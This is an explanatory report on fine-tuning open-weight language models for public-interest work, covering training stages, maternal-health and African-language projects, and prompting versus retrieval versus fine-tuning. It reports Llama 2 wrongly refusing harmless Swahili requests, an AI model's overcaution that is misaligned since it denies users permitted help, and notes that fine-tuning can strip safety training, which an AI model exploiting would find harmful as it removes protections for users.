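# Adapting open-weight language models for specialist and public-interest use

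## Open-weight models, fine-tuning and safety training

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each piece of text that could follow a given text. It writes an answer, a summary or a translation by repeatedly picking a likely piece and adding it to the text. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers set during training, anyone can download, run and train further. Universities, schools, charities, health services, language organisations, newsrooms and public agencies adapt these models for work that no ready-made product does well, or that they are not allowed to send to a company's servers. Many do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Fine-tuning changes the same parameters that hold the model's other abilities and the effects of any training its developer gave it to decline dangerous requests.

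### Weights, and who holds them

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a weight, also called a parameter, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, an algorithm adjusts the weights little by little during training so that the network makes fewer mistakes on the training data. The result is a very long list of numbers. According to *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026), Qwen-8B, a small model with about eight billion weights, takes up roughly 8 gigabytes of memory before it produces any text. That is one byte per weight. At two bytes per weight, which is common, the same model needs twice as much memory.

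Publishing a model's weights means putting them online as a file. Anyone who copies the file can run the model on their own hardware, with no connection to the developer. Most developers who publish weights do not release the training data or training code, which is why *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) separates open-weight models from open-source ones.

The alternative is access through a company's service. The company keeps the weights on its own machines, and the customer sends text through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets the customer's own software make requests. The company can log and screen those requests, correct the model for all users at once, and withdraw it. OpenAI, for instance, lists 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-5, after six months' notice, and any fine-tuned version of a model shuts down with the model it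 is based on. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning. In May 2026 it stopped admitting organisations that had never used the service, and the remaining customers cannot create new training jobs from 6 January 2027.

Downloaded weights can be used indefinitely, so the developer cannot recall them if they turn out to be dangerous, or make sure that users install a corrected version. Companies that offer commercial chatbots usually add filters that screen what goes into the model and what comes out. An organisation that downloads the weights has to supply such filters itself, and anyone else who downloads them can leave the filters out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that no central party can monitor what people do with the downloaded weights.

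### How developers make a model

Developers build a model in stages. To see what each stage adds, suppose someone types, "How can I get into my sister's email account?"

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains the network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can reproduce grammar, facts and styles, but it has not been trained specifically to answer questions. It might continue the request with "Posted in Computer Help, 3 replies. Same problem here, did you ever sort it out?", because web pages that open with such a question often continue that way. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a real example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about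 the governor of Florida, a presidential order and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which had also been through the later training stages, gave the name and the terms of office and stopped.

Pretraining is by far the most expensive part of building a language model. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, with the time each took. The 32-billion-weight model needed about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 high-end chips: 47 for pretraining and its extensions, on more than five trillion tokens, and 9 for everything afterwards. At two dollars per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. Most schools and charities could not afford this, so they start from weights that someone else has paid to train.

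In instruction tuning, the developer continues training the model on requests paired with good answers. Lambert stresses that the objective is still next-token prediction and only the data differ. The model now answers the question about the sister, possibly with a bad answer such as "Start with the passwords she uses on other sites."

In preference training, people or another model compare two whole answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developer can then train a separate reward model to predict those choices and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. A simpler method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the weights directly from the pairs. Unlike instruction tuning, both methods use examples of answers to avoid as well as answers to imitate. The invented answer becomes fuller and better arranged: "That depends on whether she has forgotten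 her password. If she has, use the recovery page. If not, start with the passwords she uses elsewhere." Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems and programming tests.

Safety training is the part of a model's training in which the developer teaches it to decline harmful requests and answer risky ones with care. After safety training, a model asked for help getting into another person's account might answer, "I can't help you get into her account without her agreement. If she has locked herself out, she can reset the password on her provider's recovery page."

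Developers usually do safety training by mixing safety examples into the two earlier stages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a project on safety training in many languages, used both stages. It first fine-tuned the model on requests with suitable answers, including refusals. The model then answered each harmful prompt three times, and where it had produced both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the project made a pair with the refusal as the preferred answer. The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model for European Portuguese whose preference training included safety data. Its 478,000 preference pairs included general safety collections and one made for the Portuguese cultural context. The term "instruction-tuned model" usually refers to a model that has completed all these stages, including safety training.

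### Fine-tuning as more of the same training

An adapting organisation that fine-tunes a model repeats the developer's procedure on its own examples. It loads the existing weights and continues from there. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the objective for supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary kind that uses requests with known good answers, as

$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{Z}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

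Here Φ stands for the model's weights and 𝒵 for the dataset. Each example pairs a request x with a desired answer y, which has |y| tokens. The term P(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) is the probability the model assigns to the next token of the desired answer, given the request and the answer's earlier tokens. Training adjusts the weights to maximize the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the aim is to make each desired answer, taken as a whole, as probable as possible.

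If a model gives the three tokens of a desired answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the whole answer has a probability of 0.04, and the natural logarithms of the three probabilities add up to about −3.2. If training raises the last probability to 0.4, the answer's probability rises to 0.16 and the sum to about −1.8. The largest gains come from tokens to which the model gave low probabilities. At each step, the software calculates whether increasing or decreasing each weight would raise the sum, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. AMALIA's instruction tuning took 14,000 such steps, covering the data a little over four times, and ran for 76 hours on 64 chips. At the price that Ettinger and colleagues assume, this would cost just under $10,000. An organisation can spend less by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added weights with the same objective.

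Accounts differ on how much a model gains from fine-tuning. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as more a way to elicit and format abilities the model already has than to teach it new ones. Lambert accepts something close to this for light training that specialises a model, but rejects the stronger view that everything after pretraining only changes style. His evidence is that pretrained models score higher on a wide range of reasoning tests after reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems. Most organisations that adapt models do light training, so they can expect to change the form and manner of a model's answers more easily than its knowledge. To add a language or a field, they may need continued pretraining, which is further next-word training on a large body of raw text.

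### Safety training sits in the same weights

A model refuses to help with the sister's account because training has made a refusal the likely continuation of requests like that one. This tendency is stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and arithmetic, not in a separate list of forbidden topics. The safety data in *How I Aligned Your Model* would have paired short task requests ("Write...", "Explain...") almost only with refusals, so the researchers added short harmless requests that opened the same way. Otherwise the model could have learned to decline requests because they were short.

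Further training can alter what earlier training put into the weights. The objective above has no term for requests outside the dataset. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on clinical notes and their summaries, the sum rises when the right summaries become more probable, regardless of what happens to the answer about the email account. The same weights produce both, so the refusal may survive, weaken or even grow stronger, and the training run itself does not show which. Someone can also remove an open-weight model's safety training on purpose, using the same kind of training that an organisation uses when it adapts a model on harmless data without that intention. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model.

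### Who adapts open models, and why

Privacy is often the deciding reason to choose an open-weight model. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) tests open-weight models on preparing data for population studies that follow the same people over long periods. The models ran entirely on local machines, so no sensitive record had to leave the institution. They reproduced human-made preparation scripts "with meaningful fidelity", though the researchers still advise a human review of the code. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, concentrates on open-weight models because agencies can run them in their own data centres. It includes models already used in KIPITZ, an application of the federal IT provider ITZBund. Newsrooms that hold sources' documents and schools that hold pupils' records have the same privacy concern.

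It is less clear whether running a model locally saves money. A local model carries no charge per question, and *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) adds that a university can use the hardware for other computing. But somebody still has to buy and run that hardware. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) names computing power and expertise as barriers, which shared research facilities and cheap hosting of open models partly lower.

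A community whose language gets little attention from large developers can train an open model on it, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts among the main benefits of open weights. Researchers care more about control and reproducibility. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, note that when a company withdraws a version of its model, nobody can replicate findings based on it. A team that keeps a copy of an open model's weights can rerun its experiment years later.

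However, open-weight models lag behind closed ones in quality. The physicists estimate the lag at six months to a year, and warn that theorists who had to rely on open models alone would be at a disadvantage. In a test of cancer treatment decisions, *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.325 for the best open-weight model and 0.372 for the best closed one. The closed model cost 5.5 times as much and more often recommended treatments that the patient should not receive. A hospital that is not allowed to send records outside cannot use the closed model, so its choice is between an open model and no model at all.

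### What researchers do with the weights

Miller and colleagues wrote their review for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, to find out what access to weights makes possible in practice. They examined about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight open model families, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and kept the 258 that used a model in a way that required its weights. They compared these with 137 papers that used closed models, and identified eight kinds of use.

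| Use | What it involves | Needs the weights? | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Sending text and studying the output | No | Left out of the count |
| Fine-tuning | Adapting a model to a task or field | Mostly | 67% |
| Examination | Studying a model's internal workings | Mostly | 27% |
| Compression | Making a model smaller or cheaper to run | Yes | 27% |
| Modification | Other changes, such as longer inputs | Yes | 16% |
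| Continued pretraining | Adding general knowledge from raw text | Yes | 8% |
| Combination | Merging models, or joining text to images | Yes | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measuring models on different machines | Yes | 1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers fall into several categories. Researchers who used closed models did little besides prompt them. The reviewers saw no fine-tuning in their main sample of closed-model papers, so they searched separately and found eight examples. In one of these, harmless training data weakened the model's refusals.

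Fine-tuning and examination depend mostly, rather than entirely, on open weights because some companies allow a limited form of each on their closed models. When the reviewers checked OpenAI's fine-tuning service in June 2025, customers could upload up to 512 megabytes of data by default and adjust a few settings, but they could not see what changed inside the model. OpenAI's self-serve training jobs end in January 2027, so fine-tuning now depends on open weights more than it did when the review came out.

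Miller and colleagues excluded papers that only prompted an open model, so the 67% describes research that needed the weights. The share of fine-tuning in all work with open models must be lower. Most of the included papers come from computer science and AI, and 87% have at least one author at a university or other educational institution. The reviewers draw no conclusions about organisations that use open models without publishing research, including most schools, clinics and newsrooms.

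## What public-interest projects have built

Some charities and health organisations describe their adapted models in blog posts, funding applications, model cards (the documentation published with a model) and, occasionally, research papers. Several of the more detailed accounts come from projects in maternal health and African languages, where organisations handle private questions in languages that large developers have covered unevenly.

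### Jacaranda Health's helpdesk for mothers

Jacaranda Health, a non-profit in Nairobi, runs PROMPTS, a free text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers. Jacaranda meant to send one-way appointment reminders but set up a two-way line by mistake, and mothers wrote back with questions. According to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026), the volume has grown from fewer than 100 questions a day to 15,000.

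Nurses answered the early questions one by one. *Technology in support of maternity*, a spring 2025 magazine report by Alramamneh, dates the first AI system to 2019. That system sorted messages by urgency and sent replies staff had written in advance. In 2024 Jacaranda completed a version that writes its own replies, using a Swahili model called UlizaLlama ("AskLlama"). Google's foundation and Canada's International Development Research Centre funded that work, and the Canadian centre also supported the report.

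Jacaranda Health's *Model Card for UlizaLlama* describes how the organisation built the model from the seven-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2. Jacaranda first extended the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, with a Swahili vocabulary of 20,000 tokens. A tokenizer designed mostly for English breaks Swahili words into many fragments, so the model needs more steps to read or write the same sentence. Jacaranda then continued pretraining the model on about 321.5 million tokens of Swahili text, less than a fifteen-thousandth of what the Allen Institute used to pretrain Olmo 3. Finally, it used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added weights, to teach the model to answer requests in Swahili and English.

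The model card shows how UlizaLlama and Llama 2 answered three prompts, but gives no test scores. Asked what causes headaches, Llama 2 replied in English that it would not use "offensive language or slurs". It also refused to write a story about a rabbit because it misinterpreted the Swahili request as an ethnic insult. UlizaLlama answered the headache question sensibly and wrote the story. Its list of ten places to visit in Kenya was weaker. The list included Mount Kilimanjaro and Olduvai, which are both in Tanzania, and ended with "Coffee Coffee Coffee Farms".

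Llama 2's refusals came from safety training that was wrongly triggered in a language the model handled poorly. A model that refuses less after fine-tuning may therefore have lost some of its safety training, or it may interpret more requests correctly.

Jacaranda later extended the work to other languages. In *Model Card for AfroLlama3*, Mwongela, Patel, Rajasekharan and colleagues describe a model for Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, isiXhosa, isiZulu and English, built on Llama 3 with eight billion weights. They trained on raw text in each language separately, then merged the results with a method called TIES. Suppose training in three of the languages changed a weight by +0.04, +0.02 and −0.03, and training in a fourth changed it by +0.0001. TIES resets the tiny change to zero, picks the direction most of the others share, and combines only the two increases. As a result, training in one language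 undoes less of the training in another.

The merged model was then instruction-tuned on about 331,400 pairs of requests and answers, including safety examples in which a harmless reply replaced a harmful one. The card again gives sample answers instead of scores. Asked in isiZulu for a story about Mr Rabbit, Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3 replied that the name belonged to a legendary Zulu warrior, while AfroLlama3 wrote a story about a rabbit. But when asked in isiXhosa for a story about a Mr Mqhagi, AfroLlama3 wrote one about a Mr Scrooge. The card gives no figures on whether the safety examples had any effect.

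Jacaranda has replaced the model inside PROMPTS at least once since then. *Demo*, a 2025 workshop paper on maternal-health models, describes UlizaMama, a Llama 3 model that was answering more than 12,000 questions a day in Kenya while an automated auditor checked the quality of its replies. MIT Solve's *PROMPTS*, Jacaranda's competition entry about its own service, describes a system based on Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. The entry has no date, but its figure of more than 15,000 questions a day matches the one NPR reported in September 2026, so Gemma has probably replaced Llama. The entry does not compare the two models. Jacaranda is also planning a telephone version for women who cannot read. According to the Agency Fund's *Jacaranda Health*, this will involve fine-tuning OpenAI's Whisper speech-recognition models on Swahili accents and on speech that mixes Swahili with English.

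Jacaranda told Alramamneh that the program still made errors in 30% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without a definition of an error, which could be anything from a vague reply about diet to dangerous advice. Nurses provide some protection. About 7% of messages contain signs of a possible emergency, and the system sends these straight to a nurse without an automatic reply. A team of 18 nurses monitors the service around the clock, and a mother who is not satisfied with an automatic answer can get one from a person.

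Javaid Iqbal Sofi, an AI policy researcher interviewed by NPR, wanted to know what happens when a woman describes something urgent and the system treats it as routine. The 7% figure excludes such cases because it counts only the messages the system flagged.

PROMPTS had reached 4.4 million mothers in four countries by 20 November 2026, according to Jacaranda figures reported in *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers* (Williams, 2026). Testing the model would not have caught some of the problems in running the service. In Ghana, response times rose over a month from under 2 seconds to a peak of 45 seconds. The outage monitors didn't detect the slowdown because every server was still online. About 5% of the 27,000 Ghanaian mothers on the service had no pregnancy status on record, and the software kept retrying their incomplete files, which slowed replies for everyone.

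In 2024 Jacaranda noticed that a few mothers had each sent more than 100 questions in six months. Many were resending the same question because the answer was slow. The model could not answer these questions with confidence, so the questions had to wait for the human helpdesk. Jacaranda retrained the model on more topics, and response times fell. Faster replies are a good reason to fine-tune again, but they are not necessarily better, and Williams reports no accuracy figures from before and after the retraining.

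### IDinsight's model for urgent messages

Identifying urgent messages is a narrower job than answering them, and a much smaller model can attempt it. MomConnect, a South African government service, has a helpdesk for pregnant women and mothers of infants that receives more messages than its staff can read promptly. *Using AI to improve maternal health chatbots in South Africa* explains that IDinsight, a research organisation that works on development programmes, had already built a tool for such helpdesks that flagged urgent messages by keyword. Keywords work only if someone has anticipated the wording, and mothers do not use the wording of medical manuals. One of the project's examples is "If my newborn can't able to breathe what can i do".

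Zhao and Samey's *Enhancing Maternal Healthcare* describes how IDinsight fine-tuned the two-billion-weight, instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 to identify danger signs in messages. The model receives a message and a list of signs such as "Baby moves less" or "Bad headache that won't go away". It returns the sign that fits best, or "NOT URGENT", with a probability and a short reason.

The project could not easily train on real messages because they are private, so Zhao and Samey generated artificial ones. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash analyse a sample from about 4,000 real messages and describe the kinds of people who wrote them, how long the messages were, and how they used slang and emojis. The same model then wrote new messages in those styles about known maternal health problems. A larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, checked that each message described the intended problem, and the project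 discarded those that failed. It used 12,000 of the roughly 13,000 remaining messages for training. The data cost around $50, including failed experiments. Because the first step sent a sample of the real messages to one of Google's models, the method did not keep them entirely in-house.

Each training run took 36 to 48 hours on a single high-end chip. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate used earlier for Olmo 3, a run would cost less than $100. The model began to overfit after about two and a half passes through the data, meaning it was learning the particular training messages and no longer improving on new ones. Zhao and Samey attributed this to the small dataset.

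IDinsight tested the fine-tuned model on 3,000 messages held out of training. It labelled 87% of them correctly, compared with 83% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, 90% for GPT-4o-mini and 92% for GPT-4o, according to IDinsight's *Gemma-2-2b-it Urgency Detection Model Card*.

Accuracy can be misleading here because most helpdesk messages are routine. If one message in ten were urgent, a program that marked everything "not urgent" would be 90% accurate and miss every emergency. IDinsight does not state what share of its test messages were urgent, or how many of those the model missed. It also reports the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen urgent message as more likely to be urgent than a randomly chosen routine one. The fine-tuned model scored 0.84, about the same as GPT-3.5-Turbo (0.83) but below GPT-4o-mini (0.91) and GPT-4o (0.92).

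The way IDinsight made the data probably explains part of the remaining gap. IDinsight used Gemini 1.5 Pro to keep only messages that clearly matched a danger sign or clearly did not, so the model was trained on few of the ambiguous cases that a human operator has to judge. Zhao and Samey read through the model's mistakes and found that several involved such cases.

IDinsight released the model and the artificial dataset for anyone to use, but there is no mention in either account of MomConnect using the model on its live helpdesk. The OpenAI models in the comparison date from 2023 and 2024, so the project is stronger evidence that a very small model can be trained cheaply for a sorting task than that it would beat a commercial service bought today.

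### HelpMum's two models with opposite results

HelpMum, a Nigerian organisation that runs WhatsApp chatbots for mothers, fine-tuned the same starting model twice, once on maternal health and once on vaccination. Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* that one of the resulting models was better than the starting model and the other was worse.

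Both projects fine-tuned Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1, which has eight billion weights, using the same LoRA settings but different data. The maternal health model, MamaBot-Llama, was trained on more than 36,000 questions and answers, about 32% of which came from a week-by-week pregnancy guide compiled by a Nigerian doctor. The vaccine model, Vax-Llama, was trained on just over 9,000, none of them written by a clinician. GPT-4o generated about 89% of these from the web pages of bodies such as the World Health Organization and UNICEF, and the rest came from chatbot conversations.

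For the test, the team had GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100 questions on each subject. Two Nigerian doctors, who didn't know which model had produced which answer, rated each one from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including medical accuracy and suitability for African health care. They also flagged answers with serious problems.

| | Starting model, maternal questions | MamaBot-Llama | Starting model, vaccine questions | Vax-Llama |
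|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Safety concerns | 8 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Unsuited to local conditions | 2 | 1 | 6 | 16 |
| All serious problems | 14 | 7 | 13 | 38 |
| Average rating out of 5 | 4.07 | 4.27 | 4.25 | 4.03 |

About two-thirds of the safety concerns about Vax-Llama involved the cold chain, the unbroken refrigeration that vaccines need between factory and clinic. One doctor noted that the model underestimated how quickly staff must use a mixed vaccine during a power cut. Local knowledge also mattered for MamaBot-Llama, whose starting model had recommended more frequent ultrasound scans than a rural clinic could provide.

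The average ratings moved by only about 5% in each case, so an organisation that looked only at them could have thought Vax-Llama was just slightly disappointing. Asking only about general preference would have hidden the problem completely. The doctors preferred MamaBot-Llama in 78% of maternal cases, but on vaccines they gave Vax-Llama a preference score of 4.16 and the starting model 4.14, even though they had flagged nearly three times as many serious problems in Vax-Llama's answers.

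Ajibade and colleagues think the doctor's material made the difference. That is plausible, but the maternal dataset was also four times as large, and vaccine storage may be a harder subject. To separate these explanations, HelpMum would have to train again with, for example, 9,000 vaccine questions answered by doctors. Both raters work for HelpMum and co-authored the study, so they were less independent than the paper's description suggests. This probably matters less because they did not know which model they were rating and one of the results reflects badly on HelpMum. A bigger weakness is that no mothers took part. HelpMum makes both models available through its website, but the study does not report whether its chatbots now use either of them.

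### Sunflower and the languages of Uganda

Jacaranda and HelpMum adapted models to a subject as well as a place, while Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, concentrated on language alone. Africa has more than 2,000 living languages, and large developers tend to start with those that have the most speakers, such as Swahili and Yoruba. *Sunflower* (2025) reports that ChatGPT officially supported 59 languages worldwide at the time. Sunbird chose instead to cover all of the languages spoken in one country, Uganda, which has about 40. It built two instruction-tuned models, with 14 and 32 billion weights, on Qwen 3, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

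The published conference version, *Sunflower* (2026), reports that the models understand most Ugandan languages better than any earlier system. Sunbird ran the tests itself, comparing its models with systems that included ChatGPT and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Amonimo (2025) in *Uganda Launches AI Language Model That Beats ChatGPT at Local Languages*. Understanding a language is also easier than writing it, so a model might understand a question in Acholi and still write an answer that a speaker finds clumsy.

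Descriptions of Sunflower's language coverage vary. Uganda's Ministry of ICT and National Guidance, whose permanent secretary launched the model in October 2025, mentions "more than five local languages". Sunbird AI later said the first version covered 31 Ugandan languages. A clinic or school that needs a particular language would have to test the model in that language.

Sunflower is still in use and has grown quickly. Its second version is a suite of speech and text models for 67 African languages. Some of the models can run offline on a device, and Sunbird also runs the models as an online service for organisations that do not want to host them. The newer models are smaller than the originals and were adapted from different models, including a nine-billion-weight version of Qwen 3.5 and a small Gemma 4 model. According to Sunbird's documentation, the nine-billion-weight model supports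 all 67 languages, while the older 14-billion-weight model supports 32.

In *Lugha-Llama*, university researchers Buzaaba, Wettig and colleagues took a broader approach, adapting Llama 3.1, again with eight billion weights, to African languages in general. Their three models had the best results among open models at the time on IrokoBench, a set of tests in African languages, and on AfriQA, which tests whether a system can answer a question in one language from documents in another.

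Such results do not automatically carry over to a particular job. Cohere Labs Community's *NILEAGI-SUB* tested small models of similar size on multiple-choice questions from Swahili education. Some general multilingual models did better than models adapted to the region, and even the best model got about 45% of the questions wrong. The team did not check whether the questions had appeared in any model's training data, so memorization could explain part of the leading models' advantage. A school choosing a model for Swahili lessons should still include an unadapted multilingual model in its comparison.

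### What the projects have in common

These organisations wanted models to sort incoming messages, write in a language that commercial products handle poorly, and answer specialist questions. Sorting is the easiest to check because each label is either right or wrong. To check written answers, HelpMum needed doctors to read hundreds of them, and Jacaranda needs staff to audit replies every day.

The models are small, ranging from two to 32 billion weights, and most have between seven and nine billion. At two bytes per weight, IDinsight's model takes up about 5 gigabytes and fits on one modest graphics card, while the largest Sunflower model takes up 64 gigabytes and needs a high-end chip. The projects also change their starting models often. Jacaranda has gone from Llama 2 to Llama 3 and apparently to Gemma, and Sunbird has moved from Qwen 3 to Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. Each change requires retraining,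 but the organisation can reuse its data, so a well-checked collection of questions and answers is worth more than any one model trained on it.

Jacaranda, IDinsight and HelpMum do not report whether their models still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning. HelpMum's "safety concerns" were cases of bad medical advice rather than failures to refuse, and questions about pregnancy and vaccines could not have shown that a model had stopped refusing harmful requests.

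Projects more often evaluate a model's answers than its effects on people. HelpMum's doctors, IDinsight's labelled messages and Sunbird's language tests were all used to assess text, whereas PROMPTS has been tested for its effects on women. Alramamneh mentions a trial of the service, published in 2025, with more than 6,000 pregnant women in Kenya. Women recruited at health facilities that offered PROMPTS knew more, prepared better for the birth and took better care of their newborns, by their own account, than women recruited elsewhere. The differences were small, at less than a tenth of a standard deviation on each measure. Alramamneh also credits the service with making mothers more alert to worrying symptoms, but the trial found no significant effect on whether they sought care for danger signs, and it was too small to detect changes in health.

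Williams cites a much larger figure from a Jacaranda presentation, a rise of about 27% in care-seeking at roughly $2.50 per mother, but does not say what the rise was measured against. The trial is stronger evidence, but it compared the whole service, including reminders, advice messages and human helpdesk staff, with no service. It therefore cannot show how much of the benefit came from a language model, or whether mothers did better with a fine-tuned model than they would have with the replies staff previously wrote in advance.

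## Deciding whether to fine-tune, and what it takes

When a language model does a job badly, an organisation can rewrite the prompt, give the model documents to consult, or fine-tune it. It makes sense to try them in that order, because each usually takes more work than the one before. WestEd, an American education non-profit that fine-tuned a model to write reading passages for school tests, gives similar advice. *Fine-Tuning Models in a Secure AI Environment* (LeBeau, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) recommends writing down exactly where the existing model falls short before spending anything on training.

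### What each method changes

Suppose a charity wants a model to sort incoming messages into "today", "this week" and "no action". It could improve its prompt by defining the three categories and including a few messages already sorted. Putting worked examples in the prompt is called few-shot prompting. It doesn't change the model's weights, and it works only while the examples are in the prompt.

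With retrieval, software searches the organisation's documents for passages related to each question and adds the best matches to the prompt. The model can then use a clinic's new opening hours or a guideline that came out after its training ended. Staff update the system by replacing a document.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the model behaves differently without instructions in the prompt. It suits tasks that people find easier to demonstrate than to describe, such as sorting helpdesk messages with an experienced worker's judgement.

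| Method | What it changes | Failures it can cure | Failures it usually leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompt with examples | Instructions | Misunderstood task, wrong format or tone, unstated rules | Missing facts, or rules too numerous or subtle to write down |
| Retrieval | Facts available | Missing, local or outdated information | Weak reasoning, wrong style |
| Fine-tuning | Behaviour | Inconsistent labels, format, style or judgement | Facts that change, tasks unlike the training data |

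If the only problem is format, constrained decoding is an even simpler fix. This is software that blocks any token that would break a required format, such as a form with fixed fields. Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs for Medical NLP*, tested it on Italian medical tasks with six models of between one and two billion weights. Constrained decoding raised the models' average score by 3.8 points out of 100, four examples in the prompt raised it by 9.4, and the two together raised it by 13.2. The examples made the models take 53% longer to run, because the models had to process them again with every request, while constrained decoding had no significant effect on speed.

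### When a better prompt is enough

Small models gain most from examples. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), a comparison of ways to classify text, four examples usually improved GPT-5.2's scores by 1 to 3%. They often improved the scores of Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, by more than 10%. On one task, the examples lowered Qwen's score by about 4%, so a project should compare results with and without them.

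Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, give the broadest recent test of how well prompting alone works. They collected 46 tests from published research, most of which had used a model trained for the task, and ran them instead with Jev, a commercial model that takes a question with fixed answers and returns a probability for each. Using only a prompt, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 46. It did so on five of the six tests with two possible answers and on none of the five with more than 300.

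Jev most often fell short because the original annotators had followed a rule that the category's name did not reveal. In one collection of hateful posts, for example, annotators had used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups, whether or not the posts called for violence. An organisation can write such rules into its prompt, but this may not be enough. In a follow-up test, doing so raised scores by only 2.5 points.

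Šuppa and Kopčan then took 13 tasks on which the prompt had fallen short and used 500 labelled examples from each, plus a few hundred more to choose between versions. Software that searched for better prompts closed a median of 72% of the gap to the published method, for about $1.66 per search. LoRA fine-tuning of an open model with 27 billion weights closed 97%, in about an hour on one high-end chip. They had deliberately chosen many hard cases, so a prompt may succeed more often than 12 times in 46 on other projects. The result is also a good reason to collect several hundred labelled examples before deciding, since both prompt search and fine-tuning can use them.

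Prompting sometimes works better than fine-tuning. *IndoNutriQA* (Fatyanosa, Erliana and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about Indonesian hospital nutrition reports. An eight-billion-weight model with five examples in its prompt scored 55.55 on a measure of overlap with nutritionists' answers, while the best fine-tuned model scored 36.34. However, the fine-tuned models were small, older types trained on only 637 examples. Some could only copy passages from a report, whereas the nutritionists had mostly written in their own words. The result is a good reason not to fine-tune an old model, but it is weak evidence about current ones.

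### When retrieval helps

Studies of retrieval in medicine have conflicting results. Patel, Khand and colleagues (2026) systematically reviewed ways to adapt language models for health care and described the methods' relative effectiveness as unclear. Much seems to depend on whether the documents contain what the model needs.

*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compared two Google models with four billion weights each, the general Gemma 3 and the medically trained MedGemma, on 1,273 American medical exam questions. Each model answered with and without retrieval.

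| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 46.4% | 47.3% |
| MedGemma | 53.3% | 51.4% |

The medical training made a clear difference of 6.8 points before rounding, but neither change from retrieval was statistically significant. The retrieved passages explained answers to a different exam, and many questions required reasoning from symptoms to a diagnosis, so looking up a fact might not have helped. The gain from medical training came from Google's own adaptation of Gemma. A clinic can download that model, but it should not expect the same gain from training on a few thousand examples of its own.

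In *MedMeta* (2026), models wrote the conclusions of meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. MedGemma, the medical model, did better than Gemma when both worked without source material. When retrieval supplied that material, there was no significant difference between them. In this task, the documents contained much of what MedGemma had learned.

The way the system searches also affects accuracy. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* tested four medically trained models. They averaged 67% accuracy both without retrieval and with a single round of it, but 75% with a system that searched and reasoned in several steps. Fine-tuning and retrieval can therefore work well together.

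A project can quickly test whether retrieval is worth building by taking 20 questions the model got wrong, finding the right passage for each, and pasting it into the prompt. A search system could help with the answers that become correct, but better searching will not fix the rest. For example, WestEd used retrieval to show its model good reading passages, but the passages the model wrote did not improve significantly. The model needed to learn to write in a certain way, and it did not learn this from the examples.

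Fine-tuning is a less reliable way to add knowledge. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), a study of models that choose between fixed options, concludes that fine-tuning can teach a model the answer format and how to choose, but cannot supply facts the starting model lacks. Medical training can make a model worse at medicine. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), a medically fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 understood medical jargon less well than the general version and was more overconfident. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) reports that adapting models for German medical use helped those with seven billion weights but harmed one with 24 billion, possibly because of how the new training was merged into the original model.

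### Small fine-tuned models against large prompted ones

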